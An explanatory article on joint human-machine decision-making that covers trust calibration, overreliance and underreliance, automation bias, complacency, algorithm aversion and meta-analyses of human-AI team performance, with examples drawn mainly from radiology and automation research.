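# Joint human-machine decision-making: trust, disagreement and their effect on outcomes

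## What does it mean for a person and a machine to decide together?

In joint human-machine decision-making, a person and an automated system judge the same case, and their two judgements are combined into one decision. Doctors, pilots, judges, benefits officers and military commanders all work this way, and the person usually makes the final decision. The machine can be anything that draws a conclusion from data, such as an alarm in a control room, a program that scores the risk of rearrest, or a language model that writes advice. Research on such pairs began in factories and cockpits, and much of its vocabulary still comes from there.

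Many examples of joint human-machine decisions now come from medicine, especially radiology. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,039 AI tools for medical imaging, nearly 80% of all the AI devices it had authorised, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

Suppose a radiologist checks a chest X-ray for a lung nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. An image classifier, a program trained on many labelled images, estimates the probability that the same X-ray shows a nodule. Somebody has to choose the threshold at which that probability counts as a yes. For the experiment in *Who Goes First?* (2022), the researchers averaged the estimates of eight neural networks for each of 33 possible findings and set the threshold at 0.6. Radiologists saw both the probability and the resulting flag. A lower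 threshold would have caught more true findings but also flagged more healthy patients. The right answer was partly a matter of opinion, because the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the images agreed only weakly with one another.

Suppose the radiologist sees nothing on the film but the classifier flags a nodule. Following the flag when it is wrong is overreliance, which sends a healthy patient for a scan, and dismissing it when it is right is underreliance, which leaves a tumour untreated. Such errors may come from consistently misjudging how much weight to give the machine. Automation bias means giving its output more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence, and automation neglect means giving it less than it deserves relative to one's own judgement. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar told Radiology Today in 2025 that radiologists show both. Even when she and the classifier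 agree, the radiologist can err by double counting, which means treating the flag as independent evidence when it is based on the film she has just read.

### Trust and reliance

How a radiologist responds when a classifier flags a film depends partly on whether she trusts the classifier. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The radiologist is uncertain because the film alone doesn't show whether there is a tumour, and vulnerable because she is responsible if she misses one. Reliance is her resulting behaviour, such as following the flag or leaving a task to the machine.

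The most cited alternative definition at the time described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and current work such as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still uses it. Some writers treated trust as a behaviour, but Lee and See objected that this confuses trust with the other things that affect behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the benefit doesn't justify the effort. Lee and See therefore kept to a model in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

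Recent data support distinguishing between people's stated trust in an AI system and their actual reliance on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they would rely on an AI system and how often they took its recommendation. Their stated attitude accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behavior, so a questionnaire about trust is a weak substitute for observing decisions.

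Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Lee and See called too much trust for the machine's capability overtrust and too little distrust. They also described two other qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If a classifier is excellent on some findings and poor on others, but a radiologist trusts it about equally on both, her resolution is low. Her trust can then be right on average but too high or too low on most films. Specificity is whether she trusts a particular function, or the system at a particular moment, rather than the system as a whole.

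Lee and See sorted the information that trust can rest on into three bases:

- *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record of reliability. The radiologist has seen the classifier catch nodules that she missed.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. She knows what kinds of film its makers trained it on.
- *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A tool meant for sorting emergency cases may be a poor fit for routine screening.

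People also infer one basis for trust from another. They may guess how a machine works from its track record, or guess its track record from what its designer intended. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be volatile.

Poor calibration takes two forms at work, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation failed, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

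Disuse is often a reasonable response to a machine whose alarm threshold is badly set. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, which multiply when designers set the threshold without considering how rare the condition is. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, about one in 2,400 films. At that rate, a machine that wrongly flagged one clean film in a hundred would raise about 24 false alarms for every cancer it found. A radiologist who learned to ignore its alarms would be right nearly every time, but wrong in the few cases where the patient had cancer.

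### Four outcomes of advice

Misuse and disuse describe habits. To count errors case by case, researchers have the person answer first, then show the advice, then record the final answer. If the question is yes or no and the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out in roughly this form:

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
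|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Studies define overreliance differently, so their rates are not always comparable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. The table counts only people who gave up a correct answer because of the advice.

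Where a person's choices fall depends on two separate traits. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a person who has it switches much more often in the top row than in the bottom row. Response bias is a general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality, and it raises or lowers switching in both rows. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who have to spot a machine's faulty outputs.

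An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Four radiologists each review 100 films on which the classifier contradicts their first reading. The classifier is right on 60 films and wrong on 40.

| | Right advice followed (of 60) | Wrong advice followed (of 40) | Total followed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 54 | 6 | 60 | 88 |
| Radiologist B | 36 | 24 | 60 | 52 |
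| Radiologist C | 48 | 0 | 48 | 88 |
| Radiologist D | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 |

A and B follow the classifier equally often, so a hospital that tracked only how often its staff accepted the classifier's advice could not tell them apart. Yet A gets 88 films right and B gets 52. B accepts 60% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which is no better than chance at telling one from the other. B would get more films right by always following the classifier, as D does.

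Accuracy alone also doesn't show how advice affected the decisions. A and C both score 88, but A lost six correct readings to bad advice and passed up six good corrections, while C was never misled and passed up twelve. Which of them a clinic should prefer depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless scan. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which people using two designs of AI support were about equally accurate, but the design built around recommendations led them to require less evidence before deciding.

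### The main arrangements

All of this assumes the advisor arrangement, in which the machine recommends and the person accepts or rejects. Nearly all experiments have studied this arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The arrangement's weakness, according to Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond AI advice*, is that it depends entirely on the person's ability to tell good advice from bad.

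A machine can also serve as an alarm, which stays silent until its estimate crosses the threshold. The absence of a flag is then informative too, and a reader who expects the alarm to catch things may search the unflagged films less closely. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to track down every detection and work out whether it is true.

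Breast screening has long used a different safeguard, which is to have each mammogram read twice. Programmes across Europe do this, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, and a machine can act as the second reader. Its value in that role depends on the person judging the mammogram before seeing its answer. Berger and colleagues study a version called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and a machine judge separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Nobody has to evaluate the machine's advice, but cases of disagreement need two people.

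A machine used as a filter acts before anyone reads the films, deciding which are read first or how many readers each one gets. If it can also close some cases by itself, the result is selective automation. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for such a system. Exams it classifies as clearly normal can be reported without a radiologist reading them, while at least one radiologist reads all the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara says around 97% of mammograms are normal, so the system could spare radiologists a lot of reading. The four-outcome table doesn't apply to the cases the machine closes, because people exercise their judgement in setting the threshold and nobody is there to accept or refuse advice on each case.

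The same software can fill several roles in a decision, depending on how people choose to use it. In March 2025, Grand Challenge, an online catalogue of medical AI, listed Vara's product for sorting exams before they are read, suggesting report text during the reading, checking the diagnosis afterwards, and making the diagnosis alone.

### From control rooms to language models

People worried about what automation leaves for the person to do long before image classifiers existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

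Both jobs are harder than they look. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over, just when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it takes more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Vigilance studies had shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

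Bainbridge argued that a company installs the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this an impossible task, because the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An operator who doubts a decision cannot trace the steps to find where they disagree with the computer unless it works by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where those are not the most efficient. She supported her argument with scattered evidence and reported no experiment of her own. She cited a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload.

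Over the next two decades, researchers began to measure what Bainbridge had reasoned about. They studied trust in laboratories, mills and cockpits. Victor Riley found in 1996 that pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. In research for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) examined the misuse and disuse of automation in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Lee and See then brought the findings on trust together in a review.

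Classifiers changed how researchers study joint decisions, because a classifier gives one answer per case that an experimenter can score, whereas a plant controller runs continuously. Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well the person, the machine and the pair each did on the same task.

Language models further complicate the scoring. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted "breakthrough" status to First Read, its tool for drafting the text of chest X-ray reports (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). A draft contains many statements, any of which may be wrong, so the radiologist has to accept or reject each one. The same two errors still occur. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions with AI teammates missed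 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right.

### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a person and a machine decide well together depends on what they are compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish two standards. A pair achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either the person or the machine alone.

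The invented radiologists show how far apart these can be. On the 100 disputed films, each radiologist working alone would have been right 40 times, and the classifier alone 60 times. B, with the classifier's help, was right 52 times. That is augmentation without synergy: the classifier helped B, and B got in the classifier's way. A, with 88, achieved synergy. (Films on which radiologist and classifier agree add the same amount to every total, so they do not change the order.)

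Augmentation is the sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because a person will be involved anyway, but it is a low standard. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the machine is more accurate than the person, the person can meet it by following every recommendation, which does not explain why the person is needed. Synergy is what most people have in mind when they expect a human and an AI to work well together, and it is possible even where the machine is as accurate as the person on average. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists who saw only the X-ray did not beat the algorithms overall, but for several conditions at least two of them did better than the algorithm on a sizable minority of patients.

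To achieve synergy, a person advised by a machine has to reject its wrong recommendations. On yes-or-no questions, the pair beats the machine only if more than half of the advice the person rejects is wrong. Radiologists A and B each rejected the classifier's advice 40 times. The advice was wrong in 34 of A's cases and 16 of B's, so only A did better than the classifier alone.

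## How do people come to trust a machine, and why is that trust often misplaced?

To make better decisions than the machine would alone, a person working with it has to reject its wrong recommendations, so they need to know where it goes wrong. Most people learn this unevenly, by using the machine. They judge it by its worst mistakes, and if they stop using it, they learn little more about it. If it works well for long enough, they stop checking it.

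### The pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust using a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant, a factory that heats liquid food to kill bacteria. Operators could run the plant by hand or leave parts of it to three automatic controllers. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments that tracked operators' trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control, and whether they used automatic or manual control.

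The first experiment included both brief and continuing faults. Each fault affected trust gradually, over several trials. Trust fell and then recovered after a brief fault, but with a continuing one, according to Lee and See, it kept falling until the operators understood what was wrong and learned to work around it.

They report that a first-order differential equation fits these changes. In its simplest form, let T be the operator's trust and T* the level at which it would settle if the machine went on performing as it does now. Then

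dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

where τ, the time constant, sets how slowly trust catches up. Suppose a brief fault takes 20 points off an operator's trust, and half of any loss fades within two runs. The operator is still 10 points down after two runs and 5 points down after four. If τ is large, the operator will go on distrusting a machine well after its repair, and go on trusting one that has got worse.

In the plant, trust did not recover fully even when the controllers became more reliable. Lee and See suggest that one reason is that an operator who has switched to manual control can no longer watch the automatic controller work. Trust in a machine that only gives advice is easier to correct, because a radiologist who ignores a classifier's flags still sees them and can later find out which were right. With a controller, a small difference in initial trust can grow, because an operator who switches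 it on sees it work and trusts it more, while one who never tries it has no reason to change their mind. Lee and Moray found that people tended to end up with either fully automatic or fully manual control.

Some faults reduce trust more than others. In 1996 Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in a machine lowered operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large, constant error. This may be because operators can compensate for a constant error, such as a pump that always runs 10% fast. People will also rely on a faulty machine if someone has told them about the fault in advance. The loss of trust was usually limited to the faulty component, and a fault in one controller did not lower trust in a similar controller that worked independently.

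People may trust a machine before they have any experience of it. Muir and Moray's operators began with faith in the machine, based on a description of its purpose, and only later judged it by how dependable and predictable it was. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and did not find that faith best predicted overall trust. Lee and See had already doubted that trust passes through fixed stages. They thought it depends on the information people have, which at first may be little more than a manual or a colleague's opinion.

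### Trust against self-confidence

An operator can trust a controller and still prefer to do the job by hand. In Lee's second experiment, operators leaned towards automatic control when their trust in the controller exceeded their confidence in themselves, and towards manual control when it didn't. A statistical model based on ratings of trust and self-confidence explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used each controller, and a third experiment repeated the result with different faults. Trust alone does not account for those figures, because the model also included a term for each operator's individual bias, and operators tended to stay with whatever they were already using.

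People's self-confidence is a poor guide to when they need help. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which the automation copied each person's behaviour and so performed exactly as well as that person. People still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. In a study of a navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they felt sure of the way, than in an unfamiliar one.

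Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran an experiment with about 150 students. On one half of a screen, they dispatched trucks as soon as the trucks filled with packages, while matching barcodes on the other half. An alert told them when a truck was full, and it was right on 13 of 15 trials. After working both with and without the alert, each student chose twice whether to use it for the next block of trials, once with easy barcodes and once with hard ones. Students who refused the alert both times had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert. The gap was smaller among those who accepted it once, and smallest among those who accepted it twice.

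The harder barcodes made the students worse at both tasks, but their self-confidence and their use of the alert did not change significantly, even though they needed more help. Patton asked about trust after each choice to avoid influencing it, but some students may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done.

### Complacency

High trust can make people worse at noticing a machine's failures. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people watch an automated system for failures while they did other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were substantially worse at detecting failures, a decline the researchers called complacency. When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Busy people have little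 reason to look at a machine that always performs the same way, but changes in its performance would keep reminding them that it can fail.

According to Lee and See, later experiments found the same result with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so it was not limited to novices or to unrealistically frequent failures. They also describe a partial remedy. In one flight simulation, giving people back the monitoring task for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of failures.

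The evidence suggests that people with trusting personalities are less prone to complacency. In another 1993 experiment with constant reliability, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency caught 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. An employer therefore could not use that questionnaire to screen out complacent staff. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

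Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove that anyone was complacent. Checking the machine takes time from other work, so a sensible operator will not look constantly. Suppose a failure is present with probability p, missing it does harm L, and each check does harm c by interrupting other work. A check is then worth making only when p × L is greater than c. If L is 500 times c and one reading in 1,000 hides a failure, p × L is half of c, and the operator is right to skip the check, even though they will miss the failure when it comes. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people check less often than this calculation justifies, which detection rates alone cannot do.

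### Automation bias

Complacency is about how closely people watch a machine, while automation bias is about how much weight they give its output. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

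Skitka and colleagues distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses an event because the aid did not point it out, taking the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing happened. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation from the aid, even when valid instruments in front of them contradict it. The four-outcome table includes commission errors, as overreliance, but not omission errors, because in those the aid gave no advice to accept or refuse.

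To check whether the students would have missed those events without the aid, *Automation* compared performance on the same events with and without it, and attributed the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to a general tendency to be complacent. People who had the aid did modestly better on the events where it worked properly. An organisation deciding whether to install such an aid therefore has to weigh a small gain on most events against a larger loss on the few where it fails, and a trial in which the aid never failed would show only the gain.

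### False alarms and misses

An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. In 2001 the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses that these failures affect. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, a term he used in a narrower sense than usual, means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent.

False alarms mainly weaken compliance, so people respond more slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that often sounds for nothing. Misses make people less confident that all is well when the alarm is silent. Patton describes a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley in which people whose alarm missed many events checked the automated task more often while the alarm was silent. Checking helps them catch events the alarm misses but takes attention from their other tasks.

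People's responses to an alarm and to its silence are not completely separate. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms also made people less willing to rely on silence, whereas misses affected only their response to silence. Someone who concludes that an alarm is badly made has some reason to doubt it both when it sounds and when it is silent. If a hospital lowers the alarm threshold and the extra false alarms worsen both responses, it may lose more than it expected from the change.

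People also judge alarms by hearsay. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses, but rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect without making the alarm any better.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on forecasting has produced two apparently opposite findings about how people treat advice from statistical models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether to tie their pay to a model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human.

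Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people make a numerical estimate, then showed them advice and let them revise. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their estimates further towards it than those who believed it came from people.

Differences in study design explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants typically had no record of the algorithm's errors, so their responses reflected what they expected of algorithms in general. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants showed aversion after they had seen errors. Someone can start with high expectations of a machine and then stop using it when it errs. Lee and See cite 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues that fits this account. People said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disuse them, and those who expected perfect performance turned away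 from the aids when they found it imperfect.

People's trust in a machine also depends on what they would otherwise rely on. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, people's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as Lee's work on self-confidence would predict. National security professionals also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A similar effect may explain why radiologists give AI predictions too little weight.

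We can't tell from these explanations how long aversion lasts. Dietvorst and colleagues measured choices soon after people had seen the errors. In Lee's plant, operators regained trust over several trials after a brief fault, but they had kept using the machine. A forecaster who abandons a model after one bad month and never looks at it again has no chance to regain trust that way.

### Learning how accurate an AI is

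A newer explanation of these effects starts from ordinary memory. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, assume that people store each experience with a machine as a situation, a choice and an outcome, and predict what it will do next by blending the experiences most like the present one. How strongly a memory counts depends on its activation:

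A = log(Σ t⁻ᵈ) + noise

Here t is the time since each occasion on which the person had or recalled the experience, and d sets how fast memories fade. If d is 0.5, an occasion one step ago adds 1 to the sum and an occasion 25 steps ago adds 0.2. One recent failure can therefore offset several old successes, even though the model has no special mechanism for distrust.

Lebiere and colleagues based their computer model on an experiment in which people searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, they could ask an automated assistant, which pointed the right way 70% of the time and answered at once, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's ratings. This supports the memory account, but both the estimate and the ratings could still differ from the assistant's real reliability.

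Coding agents, language models that write and run code with little supervision, give some evidence of how reliance changes outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its agent Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

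That differs from Muir and Moray's plant, where operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less. But neither approvals nor interruptions show whether users' trust in the agent was justified. An engineer who interrupts twice as often may be catching more errors or hindering the agent. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

A simpler approach would be to tell people how accurate the AI is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI then gave a recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their answers. About half of the participants received details of the AI's training, its overall accuracy and how often it gave each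 recommendation for photographs of people in each age group.

The same patterns appeared with and without that information. Once people already thought it more than about 62% likely that someone was over 21, the AI's agreement barely changed their answer. They changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a view they held strongly, partly because someone who starts at 5% can go up much further than someone who starts at 50%. Still, a person who feels sure about one photograph evidently doesn't always ignore the AI, so confidence in a single answer works differently from the general confidence in one's own skill that Lee measured.

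In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) propose a software indicator that learns from past outcomes when each team member's opinion, human or machine, is worth following. On data from three earlier studies, decisions based on the indicator earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original decisions. Henrique and Santos calculated these gains from decisions people had already made, so no user had to decide whether to trust the indicator. In practice, users would have to decide that, and would need to learn how accurate the indicator was.

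### How researchers measure trust

Researchers have no agreed measure of trust. Patton cites a review that counted more than 30 measures, including questionnaires, heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and how often people follow advice. People can report their trust directly in a questionnaire, but they have to interrupt their work to fill it in or wait until afterwards. Behaviour is easier to record continuously, but it also depends on many other factors, such as workload and self-confidence.

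In a review of published studies, Patton found an average correlation of 0.15 between people's stated trust in automation and their use of it, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a sample of six people. Stated trust was more closely related to how much people watched the machine. Those who reported more trust tended to watch it less, with an average correlation of −0.31 across three eye-movement studies. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

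The correlations need not contradict Lee's model, which explained most of the variation in use, because they compare different people, whereas Lee followed the same operators over time. Two operators can give the same trust rating and behave differently because one is more confident of doing the job by hand. Each may still switch to manual control when their own trust falls. Patton's table supports this, since the correlations across people in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment were slightly negative.

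Many researchers infer trust from behaviour. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that continuously estimates how much its user trusts it and responds when that trust seems too high or too low. The estimate gives about 85% of its weight to whether the user accepts the chatbot's outputs and about 15% to the user's own ratings. The chatbot would therefore overestimate the trust of a user who accepts everything only because they are in a hurry.

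### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, which are different concepts, by how often people follow an AI. An experiment that uses this one measure for both can't show that better-calibrated trust leads to better reliance, because the supposed cause and effect are the same data.

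Henrique and Santos measure trust through behaviour because, they argue, nobody has a definitive measure of what a person privately trusts. They subtract the reward the team earned from the reward it could have earned by following the best opinion on every case, rather than simply counting how often people follow advice. The difference is zero only if the team followed the right opinion every time, so blindly accepting all advice does not count as calibration.

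With one point for each correct film, the measure gives the four invented radiologists losses of 12 for A, 48 for B, 12 for C and 40 for D. B's loss is the largest, but A and C can't be distinguished unless the clinic gives missed cancers and needless scans different weights. Even then, the loss would measure the quality of the decisions. Calling it "trust miscalibration" would assume a cause that the measure can't identify, since a tired radiologist with perfectly calibrated trust could lose just as many points.

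The better reply to Benk and Sokol is to measure trust and reliance separately. Researchers can ask people how reliable they think the machine is, compare the answers with its actual reliability, and separately count how often the same people follow right and wrong advice. An experiment can then test whether calibrated trust improves reliance. Patton's low correlations are a reason to expect a modest effect, but Patton argues that trust also matters partly because people who must depend on a machine they distrust may suffer more stress and put more effort into monitoring it.

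Benk and Sokol's deeper objection, which separate measurements do not answer, is that calibration needs a right answer to calibrate against. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths is quicker, gets a correct answer, and is injured in a storm because the path has no shelter. The hiker's trust in the AI was well calibrated, but the question was too narrow. They accept calibration as a goal where the options and outcomes are known, which covers most alarms and many X-rays, but reject it as a general standard for decisions in which people are still working out what they want.

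## Do people and machines decide better together than apart?

On average, people decide better with a machine's help than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would do alone. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found this in almost entirely different sets of studies.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the first review in 2024. It covered 106 experiments, most of which tested classifiers and other predictive models. The second, which they published in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, included only experiments with generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images.

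| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Results comparing the pair with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average effect | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Results comparing the pair with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Average effect | −0.23 | −0.35 |

### What the numbers mean

Each result is an effect size called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a correction for small samples. Suppose radiologists working alone get 70 films in 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 films. A g of 0.64 would mean that their average rose to about 76 with the machine's help. A g of −0.23 would mean that a radiologist and machine together got about two fewer films right than the better of the two alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium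 one.

Dividing each gain by the standard deviation lets researchers pool experiments that measured accuracy, speed or essay quality, but the result, g, doesn't show the gain's practical size. Five extra films give a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10, and 1.0 if it is 5. A gain in speed also isn't necessarily worth as much as a gain in accuracy with the same g.

### Why the averages hide so much

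In both reviews, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments differed in their tasks, participants, machines and ways of working together, so the average is a poor guide to how well a pair will do in any one hospital or office. Even in the 2024 review, where the average pair did worse than the better partner alone, the pair beat both the person alone and the machine alone in 140 of the 315 results on accuracy in decision tasks.

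The newer evidence on synergy is also limited, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include the AI's performance alone. The other experiments can show that AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did better than the AI alone. Researchers who test the AI alone may also choose different tasks from those who don't. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. That is close to the 2024 figure, so there is little reason to think that generative AI has made human-AI pairs perform worse.

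The true gain over people alone may be somewhat below 0.53, because smaller experiments reported larger gains in both reviews. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A statistical check for missing studies found none in the newer review, but such checks can't rule them out.

Both reviews tried to explain the variation by examining moderators, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. The most striking moderator in the 2024 review was which partner was stronger. When the person alone did better than the AI alone, the pair did better than either, with an average effect of +0.46. When the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an average effect of −0.54. The newer review found that working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI was the stronger partner, as one would expect if they followed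 at least some of its advice.

The kind of task mattered too. In the 2024 data, pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number. They gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing, although that average came from only 34 results and could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can do while the person supplies the ideas. A simpler possibility, based on the 2026 data, is that pairs look worse on decisions largely because the AI is usually the stronger partner there. The AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks.

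Only three of the 106 early experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one, physiotherapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Its assessments were correct 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. Three experiments were too few to show a reliable gain. By 2026 there were more, and dividing the work was associated with better results in comparisons both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

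Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Explanations could produce these larger gains just by persuading people to follow an AI that performs better than they do, so this isn't evidence that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes.

All the moderator findings in the newer review are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, although features overlap between experiments, and did not correct for the number of tests. The link between divided work and synergy had a p-value of 0.031, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. A standard correction for even two tests would make it non-significant. Division of labour is worth testing in new experiments, but the reviews don't establish that it produces synergy.

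### A review run by AI agents

Language-model agents carried out most of the newer review. The researchers fixed the rules in advance and gave the agents 1,759 records from database searches and earlier reviews to start with. The agents followed citations to and from each paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted their averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the figures on the project's website will come to differ from those published in October.

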